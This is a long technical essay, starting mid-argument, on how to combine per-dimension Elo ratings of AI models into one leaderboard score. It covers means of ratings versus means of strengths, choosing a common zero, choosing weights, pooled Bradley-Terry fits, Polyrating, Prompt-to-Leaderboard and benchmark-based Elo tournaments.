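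The choice between the unweighted arithmetic and harmonic means therefore depends on whether the programs get equal time or equal work. If a computer spends half the day on each of two programs, its average speed is the arithmetic mean of its two speeds. If it does the same amount of work on each, its average speed is the harmonic mean. Either argument could settle the choice of p for a leaderboard only if Elo strengths behaved like speeds.

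### A common zero as a reply

Seven's best reply is that the objection breaks an assumption of the theorem, which starts from ratings on a common Elo scale. If there is a good reason to treat 1550 in coding and 1550 in writing as the same level, we can't add 400 points to the ratings in only one category. The only permissible change is to add the same number to all the ratings, which never affects the order of the models for any p.

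Seven's other chess application shows how comparisons can supply such a reason. A player could have separate ratings for playing White and playing Black. Each game pits one player's White rating against the other's Black rating, so the results show how the two scales line up. If someone added 400 points to every Black rating, every game's forecast would change and later results would contradict the new forecasts. A leaderboard could set its zeros this way if its comparisons crossed dimensions, for example by having one model attack a system that another defends. But leaderboards don't usually make comparisons across dimensions, such as between one model's code and another's poetry.

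Giving one anchor model the same rating on every dimension creates only a nominal common zero. Roberts gives a comparable example from pollution measurement. In the early 1970s, some analysts added up the masses of different air pollutants and concluded that carbon monoxide accounted for more than half of all emissions. The sum is meaningful in the technical sense, because all the masses are in the same unit. But carbon monoxide does far less harm than the same mass of nitrogen oxides. US health standards allowed 7,800 units of carbon monoxide for every 330 of nitrogen oxides. Weighting each pollutant by its severity reduced carbon monoxide's share to just over 2%.

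A builder who wants to add strengths needs a similar argument that equal strengths on different dimensions are worth the same. One option is to give the average performance of the same group of human professionals the same rating on every dimension, if the leaderboard's readers accept that standard. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) distinguishes a meaningful conclusion from one that is useful for a particular decision. A ranking that doesn't depend on arbitrary zeros can still be useless to someone who cares about only one dimension.

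A justified zero removes the objection to p = 1 but does not show that p = 1 is best. On a common scale, the builder can still use the mean of ratings or any other value of p. The builder must still decide whether a point on a model's strong dimension should count for more than a point on its weak one. Giving it more weight could suit a leaderboard meant to highlight exceptional ability, where excellent coding should outweigh poor writing.

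Few leaderboard builders know precisely where each dimension's zero should be. A builder can move each zero across the range given by plausible anchors and see whether the ranking changes. In the running example, averaging strengths is defensible only if the builder can rule out that the second dimension's zero is more than 102 points too low. Otherwise, averaging ratings is safer.

### Reasons to choose p below 0

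A negative p makes the weaker dimension count for more. At p = −1, a point on the Specialist's second dimension counts ten times as much as a point on its first. The Specialist scores 1404, and improving only its first dimension could not raise that score above 1420. Smith describes the same limit for computers. If a machine runs one program at 1 million operations per second, making an equally long second program infinitely fast only halves the total time.

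This suits work in which every part has to succeed. Suppose an agent has to write code and then explain it correctly to a customer, and that its strength on each dimension is the odds that it meets a fixed standard. Let these odds be 100 to 1 for the code and 10 to 1 for the explanation. If the two outcomes are independent, both succeed with probability

(100/101) × (10/11) = 90.0%

The odds of failure are therefore about 0.111 to 1, almost the same as the sum of the separate odds, 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11. When failures are rare, the odds of failing a task with several necessary parts are approximately the sum of the odds of failing each part. The odds of failure are the reciprocals of the strengths, so the rule with p = −1 averages them. It therefore ranks two models in the same order as their chances of completing the whole task, apart from small errors in the approximation.

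The agent's ratings are 800 points above the standard for code and 400 above it for explanations. With p = −1, its combined rating is 504 points above the standard, compared with 600 for the mean of ratings and 696 for the mean of strengths. Improving the explanations would help far more than improving the code, because explanations cause about ten times as many failures.

The argument for p = −1 holds only if each dimension has a real standard and all the parts are necessary. If a user sends coding requests on some days and writing requests on others, a failure at one doesn't spoil the other, so the argument no longer applies. A builder might also choose a negative p to stop high scores elsewhere from hiding a weak safety rating, though a separate minimum for safety may do that better.

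The combined score is as sensitive to the choice of zero when p is negative as when it is positive. At p = −1, adding 400 points to every model's second rating turns the Generalist's 146-point lead into a 46-point lead for the Specialist. For this use, the zero should represent the same standard of success on each dimension, and the builder can check that choice by measuring how often models complete the whole task.

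## Choosing the weights

The requirements for a combined rating determine the formula but not the weights. The mean of strengths and the mean of ratings each keep their properties whether coding counts for 10% or 90%. Seven calls the weights "a policy choice about the object being measured". The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008, covers indexes that compare countries. It describes several ways to derive weights from data or from experts, and similarly treats all such weights as value judgements.

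The suitable weights depend on what the combined score is meant to measure. For the random-dimension win rate, the builder needs each dimension's share of requests, which is a matter of fact. To estimate one underlying ability, the builder needs statistical weights. To measure overall strength, the builder has to decide how much each dimension matters.

### Equal weights

Equal weights are easy to explain, and nobody can accuse the builder of tuning the percentages to favor one company. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* is the plain average of three tests of coding agents: changing real software projects, working in a command-line terminal, and answering questions about existing code.

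When tests of different sizes get equal weights, each task in a smaller test counts for more. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index 방법론*, the Korean page for an earlier version, lists 113, 66 and 124 tasks for the three tests. The index weighted the tests equally, so each of the 66 terminal tasks counted for 0.51% of the index and each of the 124 questions about code for 0.27%. If every task had counted equally, the tests' weights would have been 37%, 22% and 41%.

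Weighting tests equally also differs from weighting categories equally, as in the earlier example of two coding tests and one mathematics test. Artificial Analysis weights categories equally in its broader Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each get 25%, but the weights of the nine tests within them range from 5% to 15%.

### Weights by use

Weighting ratings by usage suits a company that wants to know which model will best handle its own requests, because its records show how often each kind of request comes up. A public leaderboard has to base these weights on the requests of some larger group.

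Arena counted 160,480 tasks in one week on its agent service. Writing code made up 17.5% of them and debugging 8.9%, for a combined 26.4%. Research and lookup made up 10.8%, planning and brainstorming 10.6%, image and video work 10.2%, and document creation 9.1%.

These shares describe the people who use Arena, who may not resemble a hospital's staff or a school's pupils. A quick lookup and a long programming project also count equally. In a single week, more than 3,400 sessions ran very long chains of tool calls, and 53.2% of them were coding or debugging, about twice that category's share of tasks. People may also make fewer requests of a kind that models handle badly, in which case usage weights undercount the skills that most need improvement.

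A builder can avoid some of these problems by publishing a separate index for each group of users. Artificial Analysis does this for several professions, and weights each capability by how often it appears in the profession's real tasks. The classification of tasks resembles O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. These are the weights for three fields in an earlier version that Artificial Analysis published in Korean:

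| Capability | Legal | Strategy and operations | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Knowledge work as an agent | 25% | 35% | 25% |
| Reasoning | 15% | – | 35% |
| Long documents | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Avoiding made-up facts | 10% | – | – |
| Using business software | 5% | 30% | – |

A model that is good with business software but weak at reasoning could lead in strategy and operations while trailing in economics. No single set of usage weights would suit both professions. Frequency of use is also a poor measure of how serious a failure would be, since a lawyer may rarely need an obscure precedent but lose a case without it.

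### Weights by economic value

Another option is to weight each kind of work by what people earn for doing it:

weight of a dimension ∝ hours spent on it × hourly pay

Suppose a firm's staff spend 20 hours a week on writing, at $30 an hour, and 10 hours on coding, at $60 an hour. Writing gets two-thirds of the weight if the weights are based on hours, but only half if they are based on pay, because the firm spends $600 a week on each.

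These weights suit employers and economists who want to know which model could do the most valuable work. They leave out unpaid uses, such as help with homework or advice about a family problem. Pay also measures what the work costs now, not how much a better model would add. A stronger model may save a lawyer little time if the lawyer still has to recheck every line of a contract.

### Expert judgement

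Experts can consider factors that usage and pay don't reflect, such as the harm from rare failures. In one method from the OECD handbook, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the dimensions, and the builder averages the allocations. The resulting weights depend on who is on the panel, and specialists may overrate their own fields.

The weights that experts give also depend on how the question is asked. Under the mean of ratings, weights of 2 for coding and 1 for writing mean that a one-point gain in coding makes up for a two-point loss in writing. An expert who says that coding is "twice as important" may not mean this, so the builder should ask how many points of writing the expert would give up for ten points of coding. Under the mean of strengths, this exchange rate differs from model to model, so even a careful answer can't be turned into one weight without choosing a reference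 model.

Many published weights come from the builder's own judgement. LLM Stats (2026), a site that compares models, uses these for its overall score:

| Dimension | Weight | Number of tests | Weight of each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 25% | 3 | 8.3% |
| Coding | 25% | 3 | 8.3% |
| Tool use and agents | 20% | 3 | 6.7% |
| Knowledge | 15% | 3 | 5.0% |
| Long context | 10% | 2 | 5.0% |
| Vision | 5% | 3 | 1.7% |

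The site dates each version of its method and leaves it unchanged, so readers can recalculate the score or substitute their own percentages. It gives no calculation to support the percentages, and a reader who works mainly with images has no reason to accept a 5% weight for vision.

Some weights reflect the quality of a test as well as the importance of the skill. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tests with secret questions, because developers can't train their models on the answers. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised another index, which ranks models built to make decisions. It cut one test from 25% of the total to 10% and two others from 25% to 15%. It also added a private test at 30% and dropped a test on which most models already scored near the top.

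Giving an unreliable test less weight reduces the effect of its errors on the ranking, but it also gives less weight to whatever the test measures. If questions from the only mathematics test have leaked, cutting the test's weight from 25% to 10% implies that mathematics matters less. Anyone building the combined score who still wants mathematics to count for 25% needs a better test.

### Statistical weights

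Precision weights give more influence to ratings with smaller margins of error. If the errors are independent and every dimension measures the same ability, the most precise average uses

w_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ (1/σ_j²)

where σ_i is the standard error of the rating on dimension i. Ratings with margins of 8 and 13 points get weights of 72.5% and 27.5%. This helps a researcher who wants to estimate one ability. For overall strength it makes little sense, because the margin depends largely on the number of votes. Coding would become more important whenever more people voted on it, much as it would if the builder fitted one rating to all the votes together.

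The weights can also differ between models. Vyas, in *LLM Benchmark Results*, combines several indexes and gives Epoch AI's a weight of

30% × (1 − width of the model's interval / range of scores)

If the scores span 20 points, a model with an interval 4 points wide gets a weight of 24%, and one with an interval 10 points wide gets 15%. Suppose these two models both score 40 on this component and average 60 on the others, which share the remaining weight. The first gets a combined score of 55.2, and the second ranks higher with 57.0 only because its low score on this component is less certain.

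Correlation weights are based on how scores correlate across models. One method takes the weights from the first principal component of the scores. With two positively correlated dimensions on standardized scales, this always gives equal weights, so it adds nothing to the comparison of the Specialist and the Generalist. With three, it gives more weight to dimensions that are strongly correlated with each other. If two dimensions correlate at 0.9 and each correlates at 0.5 with a third, the weights are 36%, 36% and 28%.

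A builder who worries about overlap would want the reverse. Weighting each test by the inverse of its total correlation with all three, including itself, gives 31%, 31% and 37.5%. The first method treats agreement between tests as evidence that they measure something general, while this one treats it as repetition, and the data can't settle which reading is right. Correlations also don't show whether a skill is useful. A test that is unrelated to all the others may measure noise, or the one ability that a hospital needs.

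### Stated and effective weights

Under the mean of ratings, a dimension with a stated weight of one half also has an effective weight of one half, so a model that gains one point on that dimension gains half a point in its combined rating. Under the mean of strengths, the effective weight depends instead on the model's own ratings.

To derive it, write q_i = 10^(R_i/400) for the strength on dimension i and S = Σ λ_i · q_i for the weighted sum of strengths. The combined rating is

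C = 400 × log10(S / Σ λ_i)

A tiny rise in R_j increases q_j at the rate q_j × ln(10)/400, so it increases S at λ_j times that rate. A tiny rise in S increases C at the rate 400/(S × ln 10). When these are multiplied, the constants cancel:

∂C/∂R_j = λ_j · q_j / Σ λ_i · q_i

The effective weights always add up to 1. For the Specialist, with equal stated weights, they are

17,783 / (17,783 + 1,778) = 91% and 1,778 / (17,783 + 1,778) = 9%

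The Generalist's effective weights are 50% and 50%. No stated weights can make the effective weights equal for every model. Giving the second dimension ten times the stated weight of the first would equalize the Specialist's effective weights, but it would change the Generalist's to 9% and 91%.

The effect is smaller when a model's ratings are closer together. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a knowledge-work test that produces separate Elo ratings for analytical quality and presentation, then combines them with the share of checks a model passes. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated the model Inkling at 863 for presentation and 764 for analytical quality. Averaging the strengths of only those two ratings with equal stated weights would give presentation an effective weight of 64% and analytical quality 36%.

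#### Incentives for developers

Effective weights apply to tiny improvements, but larger ones follow the same pattern.

| Improvement | Gain under the mean of ratings | Gain under the mean of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist gains 100 on its first dimension | 50 | 93 |
| Specialist gains 100 on its second dimension | 50 | 12 |
| Generalist gains 100 on one dimension | 50 | 57 |
| Generalist gains 50 on both dimensions | 50 | 50 |

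Under the mean of strengths, the Specialist's developer gains more by improving the stronger dimension unless a point on the weaker one takes about an eighth of the effort. It may take that little, since a weak model often has easy mistakes to fix. But specialization reinforces itself, because the first rating's effective weight grows as the rating rises, reaching 95% at 1800. The Generalist's developer also gains slightly more by adding points to one dimension than by splitting the same number between both.

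This incentive is a poor fit for a leaderboard that recommends general assistants, because users would still run into the weaknesses that developers had no reason to fix.

#### Importance in the ranking

A dimension can have too much influence even under the mean of ratings. Suppose that models' coding ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points and their writing ratings one of 50. If the two are independent and have equal weights, coding accounts for

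100² / (100² + 50²) = 80%

of the variation in the combined rating. Writing can change the order only among models with similar coding ratings.

In *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (2017), William Becker and colleagues measured a component's importance by the correlation ratio, the share of the variation in an index that can be predicted from that component alone. They compared importance with the weights in three published indexes, including the Good Country Index. A component with a small weight can still score high on this measure if it is correlated with the others.

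A builder could rescale the dimensions to equalize their importance, but this would break the link between Elo points and odds. LLM Stats rescales its tests so that the lowest and highest scores among recent leading models become fixed endpoints. On a scale from 0 to 100, one percentage point becomes 2.5 points if those scores run from 50% to 90%, and 25 points if they run from 88% to 92%. Even when the stated weights are equal, a small and possibly accidental difference on the second test then counts ten times as much as the same difference on the first. LLM Stats limits this problem by removing tests on which all the leading models score within a point of each other.

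### Double counting

Two tests of the same skill double that skill's weight unless they split a single weight between them. In the running example, if the builder adds a near-copy of the first dimension and weights all three dimensions equally, the Specialist's ratings become 1700, 1700 and 1300. Their mean is 1567, so the Specialist overtakes the Generalist under the mean of ratings. If the builder instead copies the second dimension and averages strengths, the Specialist gets 1541 and falls behind the Generalist. Either way, the ranking changes without any new information about the models.

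The overlap is harder to see when the tests are in different categories. LLM Stats puts MMMU under vision and MMMU-Pro under knowledge, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes MMMU-Pro as an enhanced version of MMMU for models that handle images. MMMU-Pro makes up 5% of the LLM Stats Score and the vision category makes up another 5%, so tests that involve images account for at least 10% of the total.

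The Intelligence Index gives Terminal-Bench 4.0 a weight of 10% under coding and Terminal-Bench-Science 15% under science, so together they count as much as an entire category. Both require a model to work in a terminal, but one covers general technical work and the other scientific research, so some of the overlap may be deliberate. Their combined weight is a mistake only if the builder did not intend terminal skills to count that much.

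Correlation alone can't show that two benchmarks measure the same skill, because most benchmarks rank models in similar orders. A builder can subtract each model's overall average and then check whether the same models still do unusually well on both. If they do, it is usually better to split one weight between the benchmarks than to drop either, because averaging them reduces the noise and splitting the weight keeps the skill's share of the total unchanged.

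### The weight at which two models change places

A builder who can't justify exact weights can still find out whether they matter. For two models and two dimensions, there is at most one weight at which the order changes. If model A leads on the first dimension by d₁ and model B leads on the second by d₂, A ranks higher under the mean of ratings when the first dimension's share exceeds

w* = d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)

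The Specialist leads by 150 points on the first dimension and the Generalist by 250 on the second, so w* = 250/400 = 62.5%. The same formula works for the mean of strengths, with leads in units of strength:

w* = (7,499 − 1,778) / ((17,783 − 7,499) + (7,499 − 1,778)) = 35.7%

The Specialist ranks first under both rules if the first dimension has more than 62.5% of the weight, and the Generalist does if it has less than 35.7%. The choice between averaging ratings and averaging strengths matters only between those limits. If the first dimension is coding and the builder uses the 26.4% share from Arena's agent tasks as its weight, the Generalist ranks first under both rules.

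When ratings are close together, the two rules have nearly the same switching weight. In Arena's November 2026 ratings for mathematics and creative writing, Claude Fable 5.1 overtakes Claude Fable 5.2 if mathematics has more than 61% of the weight under the mean of ratings, or more than 60% under the mean of strengths. Equal weights give mathematics 50%, well below both figures, although the models' margins of error make the switching weight uncertain.

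A small change in the weights sometimes changes the order. Seven's equal-weight chess list puts Daniil Dubov 8 points ahead of Anish Giri. Giri is much stronger at classical chess and Dubov at blitz. Raising the weight of classical chess from 33% to just over 38%, with the rest split equally between rapid and blitz, puts Giri ahead. But Magnus Carlsen has the highest rating of the twenty listed players in all three formats, so he comes first whatever the weights.

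With many dimensions, the builder can draw thousands of sets of weights from a plausible range, recalculate the ranking for each set, and publish each model's best and worst rank. The range should reflect real disagreement about the weights, because letting every weight vary from 0 to 100% would make almost any ranking look unstable.

### How far rankings move in practice

Changing the weights can reorder much of a ranking without changing the top places. In Seven's list of chess players, Carlsen stays first and Hikaru Nakamura second when an equal average of three formats replaces classical ratings alone. But only 13 of the classical top twenty stay in the top twenty. Giri drops from 6th to 16th, and Vladislav Artemiev rises from 77th to 18th.

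The top AI models also have different strengths. When Artificial Analysis released version 5 of the Intelligence Index, six models each led at least one of its nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5's total was one point above GPT-6 Astra's. Opus led 46% to 42% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, and Astra led 63% to 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Each of these two tests has 15% of the weight. Moving 12.5 percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would erase a one-point lead, though rounding hides the exact lead. That is a large change for one pair of tests, so the order of the two models is less sensitive to the weights than a one-point lead suggests.

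Changing the weights can move a model's combined score by several points even if its abilities stay the same. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI models, lists category scores for Mistral Large 4 of 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general ability. With equal weights, its combined score is 26.0. Weighting knowledge work at 40% and the other categories at 20% each would raise the score to 29.0, while giving coding the 40% weight instead would lower it to 24.6.

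The choice of tests can matter even more. In version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model (one that its developer releases for anyone to download) was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, the best was Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind, but its developer had not yet released it for download. The best models already available for download were 26 points behind. Artificial Analysis had replaced or upgraded several tests and changed the tests' weights at the same time, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged most on Terminal-Bench-Science, which was new, and on HLE-Diamond, a revised test of reasoning and knowledge.

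Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt tested the problem more systematically in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024). They studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the models' order differed from task to task, the more the overall ranking shifted after changes that should not have mattered. So if a builder adds very different dimensions to make a leaderboard more informative, its single ranking will probably depend more on the weights.

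## Fitting one rating directly from the comparisons

All the rules so far start from finished ratings. A builder who still has the votes can instead fit one overall rating directly to them. This avoids having to set a zero for each dimension, because every vote compares two models on the same task. But each dimension is then weighted by its number of votes rather than by the stated weights.

### Pooling the votes

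The simplest method puts the votes from every dimension into a single Bradley-Terry fit. Arena's overall text rating works this way. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this "marginal" regression, because it gives the best ranking on average and ignores what each prompt asked for.

If only two models are compared, the fitted rating gap is the one at which the expected win rate equals the observed win rate. The Specialist wins 70.3% of comparisons on the first dimension and 19.2% on the second, so the fitted gap depends on the share of votes that comes from each dimension.

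| Share of votes on the first dimension | Specialist's overall win rate | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32.0% | Generalist leads by 131 |
| 50% | 44.8% | Generalist leads by 37 |
| 60.3% | 50.0% | Tie |
| 75% | 57.5% | Specialist leads by 53 |

The pooled win rate is the random-dimension win rate, with vote shares as the probabilities. It therefore suits readers whose requests resemble the voters'.

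Arena's votes are spread unevenly across categories. By November 22, 2026, software and IT services had 3,086,586 votes, or 33% of all votes on the overall text list, while creative writing had 16% and mathematics had 8% (Arena, 2026). When models are closely matched, a pooled rating behaves much like an average of the category ratings weighted by these shares. If a model improved by 30 points in software and nowhere else, its overall rating would rise by about 10 points. The same improvement in mathematics alone would add about 2 points.

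These shares can't serve as a full set of weights, because the categories overlap. A request for a Python script can count both as software and as coding, a separate category for which Arena (2026) reported 1,153,094 votes in May. A builder who wants to control the weights first has to sort the votes into groups that don't overlap. Each vote on dimension i then gets the weight

λ_i / n_i

where n_i is the number of votes on that dimension. If the first dimension has 75,000 votes and the second 25,000, equal stated weights make each vote on the second count three times as much, and the Generalist leads by 37 points again. LMArena included a different kind of reweighting in its ranking package, meant to treat models with fewer battles fairly.

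### How the choice of opponents affects a pooled fit

With three or more models, a pooled fit matches each model's total wins but not necessarily each pair's win rate. A model's total wins depend on which opponents it met. The table adds the third model from earlier, rated 1350 on both dimensions. The dimensions are equally common and the number of votes is unlimited, so none of the differences come from chance.

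| Pairs that meet | Generalist's lead over the Specialist | Generalist's lead over the third model |
|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 52 | 180 |
| All except Specialist and third model | 37 | 200 |
| All except Specialist and Generalist | 88 | 200 |
| All except Generalist and third model | 37 | 148 |

The Specialist does relatively badly against the third model because the Elo curve flattens, which limits how much the Specialist gains from its huge lead on the first dimension. The Specialist's fitted rating therefore falls as the two models are compared more often.

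Who ranks first can depend on which pairs play. Among Seven's players, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 60.9% of the time. If all pairs meet equally often, a pooled fit gives all three the same rating. If X and Z never meet, the fit puts X 77 points ahead of Y and 154 ahead of Z, although Z would beat X in most of their games. Leaving out a different pair puts Y or Z first.

Matchmaking also affects the random error, even when one rating per model describes the results perfectly. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, give a bound on the error for each pair that depends on its "effective resistance", which treats each comparison as a wire with one unit of resistance between two models. A hundred direct comparisons give a resistance of 1/100. If two models have each met a third 100 times but never each other, the resistance is 2/100, and the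 variance of the estimated gap between closely matched models is about twice as large. A second term in the bound depends on how well connected the whole network of comparisons is. More votes reduce this random error but not the differences in the table.

### A shared rating plus an offset for each task

A fit can use all the votes at once and still keep the dimensions apart. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *POLYRATING*, give each model m a base rating B and an offset β for each task t:

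R(m, t) = B(m) + β(m, t)

Polyrating chooses the values that best explain the votes, but it adds a penalty for every offset:

β(m, t)² / (2σ_t²)

The constant σ_t sets how far the builder expects ratings on task t to differ from the base. A model's coding rating therefore stays close to its base rating when it has few coding votes, and moves away as votes accumulate. The fit can also include terms for judges' biases. Dekoninck and colleagues found that differences in answer length were worth 41 points on average with human voters and 48 with AI judges.

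The penalty also sets the zero point for each task's offsets. If the coding offsets averaged zero, adding 40 points to every model's offset would change no prediction but would increase the total penalty. The penalty is smallest when each task's offsets average zero across all the models, so Polyrating uses the average of all the models as its anchor.

To test this, Dekoninck and colleagues compared Polyrating with separate fits that fixed one model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1114 on every task. Under the separate fits, 97 of 114 models had higher ratings for Chinese than overall, including GPT-4o, which was 52 points higher. Polyrating rated Mixtral 37 points lower for Chinese than its base rating, so fixing Mixtral at 1114 had raised the other models' Chinese ratings. Under Polyrating, GPT-4o was 3 points lower for Chinese, 67 models were higher, and only models from Chinese companies were clearly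 higher.

That pattern is more believable, but Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that only outside evidence, such as a benchmark, could show whether all the models are bad at Chinese.

The main practical benefit is that a new task needs fewer votes. Dekoninck and colleagues hid part of the Chatbot Arena data and measured how well each method predicted the hidden part. The table gives the reduction in votes compared with a separate fit, measured at 10,000 votes.

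| What Polyrating adds to | Extra information | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | Votes on other tasks | 77% |
| Chinese questions | Votes on other tasks | 58% |
| Coding questions | Votes on other tasks | 38% |
| Coding questions in Chinese | Votes on Chinese and on coding | 25% |
| Human votes in general | A standard benchmark | 41% |
| Human votes in general | An AI judge's verdicts | 38% |

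#### Using the base rating as the single number

The meaning of the base rating depends on the settings. Suppose every vote belongs to exactly one task and σ is the same for all tasks. With a very large number of votes, the data determine the rating gaps between models on each task, and the penalty only affects how those gaps are split between base and offsets. The sum of squared offsets is smallest when each model's base rating is the mean of its task ratings, so the Generalist leads by 50 points regardless of the vote shares.

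If σ is tiny, the offsets shrink to almost zero and Polyrating becomes a pooled fit. With three quarters of the votes on the first dimension, the Specialist then leads by 53. The same votes can therefore put either model first, depending on σ. In their tests on new tasks, Dekoninck and colleagues chose the σ that best predicted held-out votes, which is sensible for prediction but doesn't show how much each task should matter.

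Votes with no task label also shift the base rating towards performance on the tasks they involved. To get a single number without these problems, a builder can use Polyrating to estimate a rating for each task, then average those ratings with stated weights.

### Adding up the parts of a system

*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil of the team behind Chatbot Arena, presents another extension, which treats each competitor as a set of parts, such as an AI model, the tools it uses and the software framework that runs it. Each part has its own rating, and the competitor's rating is the sum of its parts' ratings. An agent with parts rated +100, +50 and −20 points would be expected to win 68% of comparisons against one whose parts add up to zero.

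Agent Arena used this model to rank AI models, tools, frameworks and agents together. RedTeam Arena used a version that updates after every result to rank models, players and the phrases that players tried to make the models produce. Updating after every result lets the ratings adapt when competitors change, but they never settle on final values. Fitting all the data at once produces final ratings, and a penalty on large ratings keeps the solution unique when data are scarce.

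The same formula can handle dimensions if each AI model has a general part that counts in every vote and a coding part that counts only in coding votes. Polyrating has the same structure. When used as intended, though, the formula describes how components work together and doesn't determine how to weigh coding against writing.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe multiplying the fitted coefficients by 400 and adding 1000 to make them look like chess ratings. If the fit uses natural logarithms, as standard logistic regression does, the multiplier has to be 400/ln 10, or about 174, for a 400-point lead to mean ten-to-one odds. With a multiplier of 400, a 400-point lead would mean odds of only 2.7 to 1.

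### A separate leaderboard for every prompt

Prompt-to-Leaderboard goes furthest in keeping the dimensions separate. Frick and colleagues noted that 0.6% of Chatbot Arena's prompts are about the database language SQL. A stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so they estimated that the site would have to collect about a million votes in total to produce one. Instead, they trained a language model on up to 1.5 million votes on 130 models to read a prompt and predict a Bradley-Terry rating for every AI model on that prompt.

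On 41,507 held-out comparisons, a single pooled ranking predicted votes somewhat better than guessing 50% every time. The best version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard improved on the pooled ranking by several times that margin, so most of what is predictable about a vote depends on the prompt.

To get back to one ranking, Frick and colleagues use a rule that any builder could copy:

1. Choose a set of prompts and how much each counts.
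2. Choose how often each pair of models should meet.
3. Predict each pair's win rate on every prompt and average it over the prompts.
4. Fit one set of Bradley-Terry ratings to those average win rates.

If the per-prompt ratings are right, this gives the same answer as an unlimited number of real votes on those prompts. It shares the pooled fit's weakness that the result depends on which models are paired, but the builder now chooses the pairings openly. The builder can also calculate win rates from published category ratings, without prompt-level predictions. With equal pairings, the three models in the running example get the gaps in the first row of the earlier table.

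Frick and colleagues also considered averaging the ratings directly, but rejected it because a higher average doesn't always mean a higher chance of winning. In the running example, if 61% of prompts fall in the first dimension, the mean of ratings puts the Generalist 6 points ahead, but the Specialist wins 50.4% of comparisons. This objection matters only to a builder whose target is the random-dimension win rate.

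#### Tests of the method

Frick and colleagues compared the combined rankings for Chinese and mathematics prompts with rankings fitted directly to real votes in the same category. The combined rankings came close to the best achievable agreement after 100 to 250 prompts, while a direct fit needs thousands.

They also built a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted rating. In January 2025 they entered four versions on Chatbot Arena as if they were ordinary models, and collected 8,616 votes. The best version scored 1389, against 1364 for Gemini-exp-1206, the strongest single model available to it. A 25-point lead corresponds to winning 54% of comparisons. The lead was 51 points when each system was scored on its worst category. A single ranking therefore misses real differences between models, but at that time, using those differences to choose a model brought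 only a modest gain for someone with a typical mix of requests.

The largest router scored 59.3% on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objectively correct answers. The best single model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 59.2%.

#### Votes that both answers are bad

One extension bears on the problem of finding a common zero. Chatbot Arena's voters could choose "Tie (both bad)", and Frick and colleagues used these votes to measure models against an imaginary bad competitor with a strength of 1. If the two models have strengths s_A and s_B on a prompt, then

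P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + s_A + s_B)

Suppose two equally strong models both fail in 10% of writing comparisons and 40% of mathematics comparisons. Each has a strength of 4.5 in writing and 0.75 in mathematics, a difference of 311 rating points. Ordinary votes could not reveal this difference. Comparing the two strengths is fair only if voters judge poems and proofs by equally high standards, but that is a much weaker assumption than assuming that one anchor model is equally good at everything.

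### Turning benchmark scores into matches

Many leaderboards have test scores but no votes. They can still use the Elo formula by treating each test as a match that the higher-scoring model wins. The scores then don't need a common scale, as in Lanctot's ranking of models across games.

Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, applied this to 288 models and 452 public benchmarks for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Hudson assigned the benchmarks to types of work, such as "Analyzing Data or Information", and ran a separate tournament for each. All models start at 1500, and on every benchmark each pair of models with a score plays a match. The classic Elo update follows, with its constant K scaled by the benchmark's weight:

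K = 32 × discrimination × coverage × recency

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Discrimination is high if the scores of the ten best recent models are widely spread, coverage is high if many recent models have a reported score, and recency is high if the newest models have one. A benchmark with factors of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 has a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. If two models have equal ratings, the winner gains 0.9 points on that benchmark, compared with 16 on a benchmark with full weight.

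Widely reported benchmarks get extra weight twice, once through the coverage factor and again, implicitly, through the number of matches. A benchmark with reported scores for 100 models gives each model 99 matches, while one with scores for 10 models gives each 9. The average benchmark also counts toward nearly four types of work, and Hudson doesn't correct for this.

The tournament runs through all the matches 20 times so that early results don't depend on the starting ratings. Fewer than 1% of the ranks changed between the 15th and 20th passes, but the ratings may still be changing. If one model beats another on the only benchmark they share, no finite rating gap fits the result, so the gap keeps growing. With K = 32, it grows from 331 points after 20 passes to about 450 after 40.

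Hudson then rescales the scores for each type of work to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so gaps between scores no longer represent odds. The score for a banking activity, such as payments or compliance, is the average of the scores for the relevant types of work. Hudson tested four ways of setting K, including giving every benchmark the same value. The resulting rankings correlated above 0.90 with each other, although the top two models in IT management swapped places when the weights depended on discrimination alone.

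#### Ratings across datasets

TabArena, a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data, similarly treats each of its 51 datasets as a match between each pair of models, and the model with the lower error wins. *TabArena* (2025) fixes the scale by giving a random forest, an older standard method, a rating of 1000.

In a pooled fit like this one, the choice of datasets sets the weights. The overall rating in *Thinking in Depth* (2026) pools 38 datasets in which the model predicts a category and 13 in which it predicts a number. This gives predicting categories 75% of the weight, the same share that put the Specialist first in the running example. *Position* (2026) avoids this weighting by analyzing three groups separately: 30 datasets with two categories, 8 with more than two, and 13 with numbers.

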